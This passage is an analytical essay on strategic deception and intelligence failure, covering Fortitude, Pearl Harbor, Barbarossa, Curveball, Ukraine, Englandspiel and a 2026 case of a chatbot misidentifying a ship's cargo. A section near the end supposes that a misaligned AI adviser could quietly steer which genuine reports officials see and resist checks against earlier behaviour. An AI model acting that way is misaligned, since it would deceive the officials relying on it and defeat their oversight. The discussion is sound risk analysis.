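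The Germans also had practical reasons to leave troops where they were. Many infantry divisions on the Channel coast had few vehicles, and Allied bombers had wrecked the bridges over the lower Seine. Several armoured divisions still went to Normandy in June, including the 1st SS by the end of the month.

The deception seems to deserve little credit for the German belief that the Allies would land at Calais, and more credit for how long that belief lasted. Hitler already had reason to expect a landing there, because the Channel is narrowest at that point. But he had no prior belief that there were 80 divisions in Britain, and he got that figure largely from sources the Allies controlled. Some accounts add that German analysts inflated the count because they expected their superiors to cut it, in which case the deception was not responsible for the whole error. It is probably impossible to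 establish how many weeks of delay the deception caused, since nobody knows how quickly the Germans would have moved with an accurate count.

### Jones's rule

This view relies most on a rule from R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the British Air Ministry during the war. As Ryan and Singer give it, deception gets harder as more channels become available to the victim, though within limits the victim is more likely to believe it the more of those channels the deceiver controls. Jones's own example was the telephone hoax, which is easy because the victim can hear the caller but not see them.

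Suppose a target can check a false story through five independent channels, and the story has a 0.8 probability of surviving each check. It survives all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. With ten checks, the figure falls to about 11 per cent. If the deceiver controls three of the five channels, only two real checks remain, and the story survives both 64 per cent of the time. In Britain in 1944, the Allies came close to controlling every channel that mattered.

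This calculation assumes that the checks are independent. If all five sources got their information from the same colonel, the story would face only one check and survive 80 per cent of the time, even though the target would think it had five confirmations.

Controlling several channels also means letting more people know about the plan. NATO doctrine recommends using many channels to make the deception credible, while under US doctrine, planners should limit the number of people who know and run the whole plan from the centre so that the channels do not contradict each other. Ryan and Singer describe both recommendations without noting the tension between them. Britain managed this tension with a small committee, strict censorship and several years of practice.

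Heuer's claim that targets explain contradictions away is a direct reply to Jones. He notes that in all 68 cases of surprise or deception that Barton Whaley collected, the target had received some more or less specific warning. The Germans received such a warning shortly before the Normandy landings, when their agent in Lisbon known as Ostro, who made up his reports for money, happened to name roughly the right stretch of French coast. The British had no control over him and had worried that this might happen, but the Germans did not act on his report.

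To allow for Heuer's point, suppose the target dismisses one contradiction and abandons the story only after a second. The chance that the target still believes the story after five checks then rises from 33 to 74 per cent, but after ten checks it is only 38 per cent. A stubborn target therefore helps the deceiver a great deal, but extra channels still make deception harder. Jones and Heuer differ over how many contradictions a target will tolerate, and neither gives a number.

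Heuer also argues that extra channels may not work as checks at all. He cites experiments in which additional information generally did not make analysts more accurate but did make them much more confident, because they fitted it into the view they already held. If this holds for governments, a target with twenty channels might be no harder to deceive than one with five, and more confident in its mistake. He allows that some new information is decisive. The Normandy landing was about as decisive as evidence gets, and the Germans still fitted it to the story, but they needed the 30 imaginary divisions to do so.

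Wirtz argues in *Strategic Denial and Deception* that a deceiver does not need dedicated channels, and that deception often works better when the information seems incidental. A diplomat, an academic or a business traveller who discovers something "by accident" makes a convincing messenger. The deceiver therefore needs less control over the target's sources, since it can use a trusted person briefly instead of running an agent for years. However, it still has to arrange the discovery, and it knows much less about what the messenger will say afterwards.

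### Dense sensors and repeated surprise in Ukraine

Few battlefields have had as many sensors as Ukraine. Drones monitor the front continuously. Ryan and Singer note that anyone willing to pay can buy good images of most of the Earth's surface, and they conclude that nearly every state or armed group now has the means to see through a deception. On a simple reading of Jones's rule, large surprises should have become rare.

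On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed the border into Russia's Kursk region and took hundreds of square kilometres within about a week. According to Ryan and Singer, Ukraine had encouraged both the Russians and its own allies to keep believing that it could not attack on a large scale. Heuer recommends this kind of deception, which confirms what the target already believes, and it did not require control over Russian satellites or drones. Russia may even have detected the preparations, only for its commanders to dismiss the warning. Andrei Gurulyov, a Russian member of parliament and retired general, said afterwards that a report of Ukrainian preparations had gone to the military leadership about a month earlier, and that the answer from above was not to panic.

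The second surprise came days after Ryan and Singer had finished their study. On 1 June 2025, after a year and a half of planning, Ukraine launched 117 drones at Russian bomber bases from lorries parked nearby. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drones had travelled under the roofs of wooden cabins, and the drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps half of those destroyed.

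These cases do not refute Jones, but they show that his rule is easy to misapply. A channel can check a story only if it would show something different when the story is false. A satellite photograph of a lorry carrying cabins looks the same whether or not there are drones in the cabin roofs, so taking more photographs does not help. For the Siberian base, the only useful check may have been a policeman opening a cabin. At Kursk, the sensors could show soldiers near the border but not their orders. Dense sensing makes it hard to lie about where an army is, but it reveals much less about what the army intends or what is inside a closed box.

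Ukraine also lost the advantage when sensors supported what Russia already expected. In the summer of 2023 it attacked in the south, where Russia had spent months building fortifications in view of satellites, and it got no comparable surprise. The Kursk operation and the bomber raid each needed a small group of people to keep a secret, and each gave Russia little time to respond once it had begun. Nothing in the Ukraine war is quite like Fortitude, which had the much harder task of deceiving the Germans for weeks after they could see the real attack.

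Smaller deceptions are common in the war in Ukraine. Ryan and Singer describe how Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines to play recordings of soldiers' voices before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Russia sends dozens of decoy drones on most nights to overload Ukraine's air defences. Neither side controls the other's sensors in these cases. The decoys work by multiplying the possible targets, and they have to fool the defenders for a few minutes at most.

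Publicly available sources may also become less useful as a check. The Observer Research Foundation's *Counter-OSINT and Its Implications for India's Security Strategy* (2026) describes how governments have tended to treat open-source intelligence, such as commercial imagery, social media and shipping data, as a safe way to confirm other reports, and examines the use of these same sources for deception. A government gains nothing by checking a doubtful report against social media if the deceiver has also been posting there.

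### Content was never the scarce part

Masterman, Howard and Holt wrote about human agents and say nothing about AI. Their work suggests that AI supplies the ability to invent convincing falsehoods, which deceivers already had. Garbo used a guidebook to write convincing reports, supposedly from a country he had never visited. The Allies had people who could invent a plausible division. Unlike other deceivers, they also had agents whom the Germans trusted, the means to read German reactions, and an island from which little other information got out.

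The five checks give a rough idea of how much better content helps the deceiver. Suppose two of the target's five channels carry documents and recordings, and AI makes forgeries in both perfect. The other three channels are satellites, radio intercepts and a human source, and the story still survives each with probability 0.8. Its overall chance of survival rises from 33 to 51 per cent. Controlling any three of the five channels would raise it further, to 64 per cent, with no change to the other two. Even a perfect forgery works only if the target takes it seriously. According to one of the maxims in Ryan and Singer, apparent windfalls attract close scrutiny and often disbelief, but in Whaley's ten cases of leaked plans, the enemy believed every fake.

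The political scientist Jon Lindsay is the most prominent proponent of this view who addresses AI directly. In *Age of Deception*, Lindsay (2025) argues that success in what he calls secret statecraft depends less on sophisticated technology than on political context. A spy or hacker needs a disciplined clandestine organisation and a target institution whose trust an outsider can abuse. With both, they can keep a secret channel open for a long time. Lindsay applies this argument to cases from the codebreakers at Bletchley Park to the exploding pagers that Israel used in 2024. He expects AI not to change the pattern, "because technology did not create these patterns in the first place". He also thinks that complex digital systems create new opportunities for defenders to deceive intruders and for everyone to deceive themselves.

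In *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, Healey (2026), who worked on cyber policy in the White House, reviews Lindsay's book with both admiration and annoyance. He accepts Lindsay's account of elite operations against well-defended targets, but objects that Lindsay built a general theory on four main cases, all involving highly capable states, and neglected the far more numerous ordinary attacks. Groups of mostly teenagers and people in their early twenties, using only modest technique, have repeatedly broken into companies as well defended as Microsoft. People click on phishing messages written by AI nearly half the time, more than four times as often as on traditional ones. Healey also doubts that defenders will benefit from AI as soon as attackers do, and asks how anyone can be sure that deception will follow the old pattern when most of the participants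 are not human.

Healey's figures are strong evidence about crime, but they only partly apply to strategic deception. A criminal who succeeds with one victim in a hundred can make a living by writing to a hundred thousand people. At the same success rate, a deceiver who needs one particular president to believe one particular thing has a 1 per cent chance. Volume might still help him reach the president's staff, since he could try hundreds of officials and need only one to be careless, but that would be a gain in access, which is what Lindsay and Jones say matters.

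Volume matters more when the aim is to confuse. A misleading deception requires control of the target's channels, because one credible contradiction can give away the truth. An ambiguity-increasing deception needs only enough plausible alternatives, and the deceiver can leave the true reports among them. AI can produce alternatives in any quantity. Ryan and Singer report speculation that an army could model its own forces in detail and use the model to thicken the "fog of war" for anyone trying to track them. The case that deception is hard is therefore weakest for this second kind, although, as with the phantom sites, each further alternative adds less. *The Erosion of Secrecy Under AI-Enhanced Surveillance*, an online essay, predicts a similar long-run change, in which AI and independent sensors make outright lies more fragile and those who want to control others steer attention instead.

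AI may also make trusted human agents harder to obtain. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-assisted surveillance will make it harder for officers to recruit and run spies. A deceiver trying to build another Double-Cross system abroad would face the same difficulty. But AI can also help deceivers, and the article tells officers to watch for fabricators who use it. Ostro and the early Garbo made a living from invented reports without any government's help, and a language model would have spared them most of the work.

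Jones's rule also assumes that the channels stay separate until they reach someone who can compare them. Healey writes that the computer worms of the early 2000s spread so fast because nearly all computers had the same flaws. A ministry that runs all its sources through one AI system may have a similar problem, because anyone who could alter that system's output would not need to control the sources.

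## The view that governments mostly mislead themselves

Heuer and Jones disagree about how much of the target's information a deceiver has to control, but both write about targets that an enemy is trying to fool. Some scholars of surprise attack think the enemy's deception usually contributes less to the surprise than the victim's own mistakes. They think the victim tends to have enough true information to act on, but loses track of it, doubts it or decides that it can wait. If they are right, forged evidence matters less than how officials handle genuine evidence, and AI could do serious harm inside a government that nobody is deceiving.

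### True signals among irrelevant ones

The view goes back to the historian Roberta Wohlstetter and her *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of what American officials knew before Japan attacked the US Pacific Fleet on 7 December 1941. She called the clues that pointed to the attack "signals" and the competing or irrelevant information "noise". US codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, and in October 1941 they translated a request from Tokyo for its consul in Honolulu to report which warships lay in which part of Pearl Harbor. After the attack, the request looked like an unmistakable warning. But Tokyo was also asking its consuls about ships at Panama, Manila and ports on the American west coast, so at the time it was one of many such requests.

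Plenty of other information pointed away from Hawaii. History News Network lists warnings about Siberia, the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and, most often, the Panama Canal. Japan did attack the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. The clues about Hawaii were scattered among several agencies, which passed some on slowly and withheld others to protect secrecy, and nobody at the centre put them together.

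Hindsight makes such clues look much stronger than they were. Suppose an intelligence service receives 200 reports, 40 pointing to each of five possible targets. After an attack on Hawaii, an investigator can pick out the 40 Hawaii reports and wonder how anyone missed them, but before the attack the service had just as many reports for each of the other four targets.

The same numbers suggest why an enemy may add little. If Japan had planted 20 false reports about Panama, Hawaii's share would have fallen only from 20 per cent to 18. Forgery does more when there is little noise to begin with. Had 10 of only 12 reports pointed to Hawaii, the same 20 forgeries would have cut its share from 83 per cent to 31. (Counting reports is crude, because one trusted source can outweigh fifty rumours.)

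The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, put more weight on organisational failures, which can occur without an enemy lying. In a passage reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he attributes surprise partly to dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is watching, and to people waiting to act until they are sure the moment has come, when it is usually too late. He also thought officials watch a few familiar dangers out of routine and neglect more likely ones.

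### Why Betts expects failures to continue

Wohlstetter wrote mostly about information that no one put together. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst failures come later, when leaders hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He held that collectors of information seldom make the most crucial mistakes, analysts only occasionally do, and the officials who use their work make them most often. An essay on the site E-International Relations applies this to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Presidents Clinton and Bush and their advisers knew that Osama bin Laden was a serious threat, and the president's daily brief of 6 August 2001 described likely targets and methods. Bush's cabinet did not meet to assess a draft of a new al-Qaeda policy until 4 September.

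Betts did not think that reorganising intelligence agencies would solve the problem, partly because fixing one failure can cause another. A US Senate committee criticised officials for relying on the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis, a habit that contributed to the American failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. A year earlier, before the Arab-Israeli war, officials had set aside raw warning signs because analysts played down the chance of war in their finished analysis. A rule telling officials to trust finished analysis would therefore have helped in 1974 but done harm in 1973. Reforms also weaken once the memory of a disaster fades. Betts thought some failures were inevitable, but he accepted that modest reforms could make them rarer.

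His argument could be criticized for relying on hindsight, an objection he partly anticipated. He repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, rejected every prediction of war that reached him, and boasted that he was "only wrong twice". The official was right in nearly every year of his career. A leader who dismisses warnings may likewise be judging the odds sensibly, and a list of the attacks he missed is not enough to determine whether he was.

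Successful warnings are also hard to recognise, because if a country mobilises and the attacker then cancels, the warning looks like a false alarm. According to Betts, David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, lost credibility when no attack came in May 1973, and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers. When he was right in October, he could not persuade his colleagues.

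### Stalin in 1941

The German attack on the Soviet Union is probably the best test of this view, because the Soviets had so many warnings and Germany also worked hard to deceive them. More than three million German troops crossed the border on 22 June 1941. Barton Whaley's *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) lists more than 80 earlier warnings. The US State Department told the Soviet ambassador about the German plan in March. In April Churchill sent Stalin a message about German tank divisions moving into southern Poland. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy with friends in the German embassy in Tokyo, reported in May and June that an attack was close. On 17 June Soviet state security passed on a report from Harro Schulze-Boysen, an officer in the German air ministry, that preparations for the attack were complete and it could come at any time. Stalin wrote on the report, with an obscenity, that its source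 was a "disinformer".

Various sources had also named dates in April, May and early June, and each had passed without an attack. Some of those sources may have been right when they reported, because Hitler had wanted his forces ready by 15 May and then postponed the attack. Moscow could not tell whether a warning had been false from the start or the Germans had changed their plans.

German planners offered several explanations for the build-up. In February the German high command instructed its staffs to present the troops in the east as a huge feint to distract from an invasion of Britain. In June the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, published an article hinting at that invasion and then had the police seize the newspaper, as if he had given away a secret. Orests Berlings, a Latvian journalist recruited by the Soviet intelligence chief in Berlin, was really working for the Gestapo,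 and his reassuring reports went to Stalin.

There was also a rumour that Germany would make demands before it attacked, perhaps for Ukrainian grain or for oil. Stalin seems to have expected this anyway. Hitler had made demands of Czechoslovakia and Poland before he moved against them, although he had attacked Yugoslavia that April without an ultimatum. For someone who expected demands, further German divisions at the border were hardly evidence of an attack, since Germany would also need them to back up an ultimatum. Reports that are equally likely under both explanations do not change the odds between them, even if there are a hundred. On 14 June Soviet newspapers carried an official statement denying that Germany had made any demands, apparently in the hope of drawing a friendly reply from Berlin. Berlin did not reply, and Stalin could still believe that Germany would not attack until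 it had made demands.

Stalin's officers had strong reasons not to correct him. By early 1940 his police had shot four former heads of military intelligence. They arrested a fifth, Ivan Proskurov, days after the German invasion in June 1941 and shot him that October. Filipp Golikov, who had replaced Proskurov in 1940, sent Stalin a summary in March 1941 that included a fairly accurate version of the German plan. It described three army groups advancing towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, and gave a date between mid-May and mid-June. But Golikov concluded that Germany would probably attack only after defeating Britain or making peace with it, and that talk of war that spring was disinformation from British or perhaps German intelligence. He may have believed this, but it was also the safe thing to write.

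McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, makes a similar point about the leaders of many newer nuclear powers. They run personal regimes with few institutions to restrain them, so their biases have more influence on what the state does. Two of the biases she lists, overconfidence and the illusion of validity, fit Stalin well enough, though her article is about the present.

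### How much the German stories added

Whaley thought German deception mattered a great deal, and he offered the case as a correction to Wohlstetter's view that warnings get lost in natural noise. In his account, the Germans replaced Stalin's uncertainty with a clear but false expectation that an ultimatum would precede any attack. Gabriel Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion* (1999) gives more weight to Stalin's own suspicion that Britain wanted to drag him into the war. On 10 May Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Scotland on his own initiative, not as part of a German deception. Stalin suspected a deal between Britain and Germany and trusted British warnings even less.

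The measure used earlier for the effect of a confirming story, *p*₁ − *p*₀, helps a little here. Without any German stories, Stalin would still have believed that Hitler would avoid a war on two fronts, he would still have distrusted Churchill, and his officers would still have been frightened. He also had a practical motive for delay, because the Red Army was expanding and he did not expect it to be ready before 1942. *p*₀ was therefore high. The stories probably mattered most in the last weeks, when Stalin's existing beliefs could no longer explain the size of the build-up but the rumour of a German ultimatum could. It is unclear how much of that rumour the Germans planted and how much was guesswork by diplomats and journalists.

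Stalin also hedged more than the popular account suggests. That spring he called up about 800,000 reservists, supposedly for training, and began moving armies west. But he refused his generals' requests for a full alert until the night of the attack. The order that followed reached many units too late, and it also warned commanders not to respond to provocations. So he was more confident that he would have warning of a war than that peace would last, and the German stories helped convince him that the warning would come.

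### Curveball

Stalin rejected true reports, whereas the United States accepted false ones from a single man before it invaded Iraq in 2003. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, had arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the BND, the German foreign intelligence service, that he had worked on lorries fitted out to make biological weapons.

The BND questioned Curveball until September 2001 and passed almost 100 reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), but it would not let American officers interview him. The DIA saw its job as passing the reports on and did not try to establish whether he was truthful. Only one American intelligence official is known to have met him before the war. That official, a Defense Department specialist, went in May 2000 to check Curveball's claim that he had been present at a fatal accident with a biological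 agent, but the medical evidence was inconclusive. The specialist noticed that Curveball seemed hung over and spoke good English, although the BND had told the Americans that he spoke none.

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of US assessment, stated that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological agents. The presidential commission that investigated the failure, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found in 2005 that this judgement rested almost entirely on Curveball. People at several points in the chain had doubted him, but their doubts went no further. In autumn 2002 a BND officer in Washington warned Tyler Drumheller, the head of the CIA's European division, that Curveball might be a fabricator. When Drumheller's staff raised this, a CIA weapons analyst answered that she had confirmed some of Curveball's details on the internet, and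 one of the doubters recalled replying that he had got them from there.

Satellite images also showed a wall where Curveball had said the lorries drove in and out. Analysts decided that Iraq had put up the wall to mislead them. Their general suspicion of deception protected a false belief, as Heuer had predicted.

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council about an eyewitness, whom he described as an Iraqi chemical engineer who had supervised one of the mobile plants. This was the source code-named Curveball. Powell said that three other sources supported his account. The Defense Intelligence Agency had judged one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his reports, and the CIA officers preparing the speech did not realize he was the same man. The day before the speech, the specialist who had met Curveball wrote to a CIA manager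 about his concerns. The manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, and that the people in charge were probably not much interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about.

That answer supports Betts, because it suggests that the leaders had already decided. Powell's case fits less well. He had spent days at CIA headquarters going through the evidence and trying to remove weak claims, and nobody gave him the warning about Curveball. For Powell at least, the failure was closer to the one Wohlstetter described, in which people inside the government had the right information but didn't get it to the person who needed it.

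Curveball did lie, and in 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had wanted to help bring down Saddam Hussein. But he had no team, no feedback from Washington and no control over any other channel. He could not have made the BND keep the Americans away from him, or made analysts explain away the wall. Deceivers with far greater resources have achieved less, and his greater success was mostly due to the organisations that handled his story.

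### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN described a similar failure, this time involving AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the false report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. They relied on four anonymous sources.

An analyst in US Special Operations Command was looking into a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the military circulated it.

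Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. According to CNN's account, reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked more closely at the report just before the planned operation. They learned that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

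The error entered the warning chain at the analyst's stage, where the chatbot interpreted the manifest and the intercepts. No one has reported an earlier fault, and both sources may have been genuine. The second use of AI, to rewrite the conclusion, made it look like an ordinary intelligence report, so later readers had no obvious reason to treat it differently from the hundreds of sound reports in the same format. If the chatbot expressed any doubt, the published accounts don't indicate that the rewritten report included it. Gatekeepers either did not check the report or checked it without going back to the evidence, and commanders acted on it.

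The operation stopped because a person read the underlying intelligence. CNN did not report why officials took that second look. If boarding a foreign ship always requires such a review, the warning chain worked, though very late, but if one officer happened to be uneasy, the US was lucky. CNN also reported that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no common standard for verifying what the systems produce.

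This was an error, not deception. Nobody is reported to have planted the manifest, tampered with the chatbot or chosen the false story, and nobody stood to gain from it. Biddle (2026) points out in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the chatbot was under direct human supervision throughout, unlike the rogue systems that get most public attention.

The details of the incident are uncertain. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was bound, and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to questions. The claim that the incident nearly caused a war is one source's opinion, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest.

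Human analysts have made almost the same mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks. When Saudi inspectors and American advisers searched it at the port of Dammam, they found none of the chemicals. We can't tell from one case of each kind whether AI makes such errors more common. But the Yinhe dispute lasted long enough for diplomacy and an agreed inspection.

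It would help to know what the analyst asked. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror*, a review article from April 2026, argues that people come to chatbots with prior beliefs and ask leading questions. American forces were then at war with a country whose nuclear programme had worried Washington for decades. An analyst who asked whether a cargo could have nuclear uses might get a yes for many industrial goods, and might mistake that for a finding. Automation bias could then have led the analyst to accept the answer without checking it. This is speculation about the ship, but it shows how an AI system could strengthen a preconception without an enemy's involvement.

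People can also miss a warning without any AI mistake. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators of an American missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 mainly blamed an analyst's note that others had missed and computer systems that did not exchange information. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. Better software might have passed the note on, so such cases weigh against removing AI from the warning chain altogether.

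### Human weakness at machine speed

Wohlstetter and Betts wrote before such systems existed. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin extended a similar argument to AI in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2026. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI could cause a nuclear war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending harm. AI would only have to give more information, faster, to leaders whose judgement is already weak under such conditions. They link to the CNN report as an example of false output, but much of their argument concerns true information.

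Slovic and Lin's main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran, which a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner and without further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among those told it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and 27.6 per cent among those told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that feelings do not keep pace with the number of deaths.

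Later in the study, the participants saw both strikes together. Support for killing 2 million fell to 5.1 per cent, but combined support for the two strikes rose to 40 per cent. About 35 per cent must therefore have chosen the smaller strike, slightly more than had accepted it on its own, now that 100,000 deaths looked moderate next to 2 million.

Nobody had lied to these people. Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information from AI cannot by itself ensure that leaders give proper weight to the suffering behind it. The result also has an implication for deception that they do not draw. Whoever writes the list of options can move a decision by several points without making a false statement, so fact-checking would not catch the influence.

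The experiment is limited evidence about leaders because its participants were members of the public answering a hypothetical question, with no advisers, no responsibility for the outcome and no enemy who could strike back. It also did not involve AI. The link from numbing in a survey to AI causing a war depends on Slovic and Lin's account of crises, in which warnings and images arrive faster than people can take them in and an official interprets an ambiguous movement of missile launchers as preparation for an attack.

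Their point about volume is easier to defend. Suppose a unit writes 20 intelligence reports a week and 1 per cent of them contain a serious error. That is about 10 bad reports a year. If AI lets the unit write 200 a week at the same error rate, it produces about 104 bad reports a year, and each report gets a tenth of the scrutiny unless the unit also hires reviewers. A large rise in volume is likely, because the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* (2026) quotes from a Pentagon memo about plans to give AI models to three million military and civilian personnel at all classification levels.

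Slovic and Lin worry that leaders will act too soon, while Schelling worried that they would wait too long. In the cases here, Stalin waited too long, the United States acted too soon on Curveball's claims, and American forces were minutes or hours from acting on the chatbot's mistake. A government that misleads itself tends to err toward what it already expects or wants, which may be peace or war. A general instruction to be more cautious, or more alert, would therefore help in some cases and hurt in others.

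### Why the blame is hard to divide

A leader's false expectation and an enemy's false story can each make the other more effective, so blaming one more doesn't require blaming the other less, although people often speak as if it did. Suppose an attack has a 5 per cent chance of catching a country unprepared when neither is present. The expectation alone raises the chance to 40 per cent, the story alone raises it to 20, and the two together raise it to 90. Removing the story would then lower the chance by 50 points, and removing the expectation would lower it by 70. Those reductions add up to 120 points, more than the 85 points by which the two causes together raised the chance, and either cause can truthfully be called the main reason for the surprise.

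Stalin was probably misled both by the Germans and by himself. The story that Germany would issue an ultimatum before attacking worked because he already expected one, and it let him keep expecting one by explaining why three million German troops were on his border. His self-deception is therefore weak support for the view that enemy deception matters little, and German skill does little to excuse him.

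Blaming one party can shield others from blame. In July 1941 Stalin blamed German treachery, which spared him awkward questions. In 1956 his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, blamed Stalin, which was convenient for everyone who had served under him, including Golikov, who became a marshal in 1961. The commission that examined Curveball had authority to study the intelligence agencies but not how political leaders used their work, so the agencies got most of its criticism. Blaming a chatbot for the Chinese ship would likewise excuse the officers who sent up aircraft because of its answer.

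Lin's earlier work allows for both causes. His *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (2026) treats deliberate disinformation and true but misleading information as parts of one problem, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes his warning that AI may overload analysts and also exploit weaknesses in people and institutions. An enemy looks for the same weaknesses that cause honest mistakes. After CNN's report, any government that wanted a clash between the United States and China knew that a misread cargo list had nearly sent armed Americans aboard a Chinese ship. It could try to cause the same error on purpose by planting a list that a chatbot would misread.

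## The view that the trusted AI adviser is the main danger

A planted cargo list would do damage only if the chatbot misread it and nobody checked the original. People who hold the fourth view worry about a later stage, when officials have used an AI adviser for years, found it nearly always right and mostly stopped reading the originals. Whoever decides the adviser's answers then has a controlled channel into every office that relies on it. That could be a foreign service that has tampered with the system, or the model itself if it is misaligned. Either would hardly need to forge anything, because the adviser affects which genuine reports officials see and how much weight they give each one.

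The people who come closest to this view work on AI and arms control, and historians of wartime deception did not propose it. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a US programme to connect sensors with commanders, in which AI would sort and analyse incoming information. The programme also covers nuclear command. They think companies will probably build their most advanced models into military tools, and they see no good way to check those models first. Arms inspectors have had physical tests. For example, a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so experts built equipment that could tell them apart by their neutrons. According to Fujimoto and Benz, no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will do harm.

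### Captured radios in the Netherlands

Germany ran a trusted channel into a British secret service for about two years. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), set up to arm resistance movements in occupied Europe, was parachuting agents into the Netherlands. German intelligence caught nearly all of them and used their radios to ask London for more agents. The Germans called the operation Englandspiel, the England Game. MI5 was doing much the same to Germany with the Double-Cross system.

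The deception began when the Germans caught Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator, on 6 March 1942 and persuaded him to keep transmitting. SOE operators put agreed errors, known as security checks, into their genuine messages so that London would know a message without them came from an impostor or a prisoner. Lauwers left out both of his checks and also worked the letters CAU and GHT into his messages. London accepted the messages anyway and told him to receive another agent, whom the Germans arrested when he landed on 27 March.

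Other captured operators also left out their checks. The Independent reports that London radioed one of them, "You ought to use your security checks," which revealed to the Germans that the checks existed. By April 1943 the Germans controlled 18 radio channels to London.

London's reasons for ignoring the missing checks are not entirely clear. Genuine agents in other countries made many coding mistakes, so an officer who wanted to believe in a Dutch agent could explain a missing check as carelessness. SOE was also competing with MI6, the older intelligence service, and would have found it painful to admit that its Dutch network was under German control. M. R. D. Foot, SOE's official historian, blamed good German police work and incompetence in London.

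At least one person in London, SOE's head of codes Leo Marks, worked it out. He later claimed to have noticed that the Dutch messages, unlike everyone else's, contained no coding errors. He suspected that expert cryptographers were writing them in comfort. He tested this by sending a message so garbled that no ordinary agent could have deciphered it, and the reply showed that someone had. Marks reported his suspicions in January 1943, but his superior had told him not to discuss the matter, and months passed before anyone acted.

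The Germans captured 54 SOE agents, and only four survived. They also took hundreds of tons of weapons and explosives that Britain had meant for the Dutch resistance. In less than a year the Royal Air Force lost 12 aircraft flying these missions. The damage continued after the operation ended, because the British no longer trusted the resistance. When British airborne troops landed in the Netherlands in September 1944, they had orders not to work with the resistance, which deprived them of badly needed information and communications.

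In autumn 1943 two captured agents escaped and made their way back to London with the truth. The Germans had already sent a message, supposedly from another agent, saying that the two had changed sides, and Britain imprisoned them until after the Normandy landings. A trusted channel can therefore discredit the people who contradict it as well as carry a false story. But the Germans did not control all of Britain's evidence. The air force had stopped flying the missions after May 1943, before the two men escaped, because its aircraft always reached the drop zones unopposed and came under fire on the way home. It was relying on its own losses, which the Germans could not disguise over the radio. A government that ran all its sources through one AI system might have no separate evidence like that.

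Security checks also depend on the sender being trustworthy when they are set up. Lauwers was loyal when he and London agreed on his checks, so London knew what his genuine messages should look like. If an outsider tampers with a sound AI system, officials can similarly compare its answers with its earlier ones. But if a model has had unintended aims since its training, they have no trustworthy earlier version to compare it with.

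### Why a deceiver waits

The Germans were able to use their channel constantly because the agents they caught had no way to complain. Most secret assets are harder to use twice, because surprising an enemy with one usually risks revealing it. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, pointed out that the owner of a double agent, a broken code or a new weapon therefore has the same decision to make about how long to keep it in reserve. *Deception Maxims* gives the answer from Axelrod's model, which is to wait until the stakes pass a threshold.

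Suppose the stakes are 1 on 99 per cent of occasions and 100 on the other 1 per cent. A deceiver who uses the asset gains twice the stakes but cannot use it again. Each time the deceiver holds back, they lose the stakes and have a 1 per cent chance of also losing the asset, perhaps because the enemy changes a code. Using the asset on the first occasion gives an expected gain of 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 200, or about 4.

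Now let *V* be the value of the asset to a deceiver who waits for the large occasion. One time in a hundred the large occasion comes and yields 200. Otherwise the deceiver loses 1 and has a 99 per cent chance of still holding an asset worth *V*. So

*V* = 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × (−1 + 0.99*V*),

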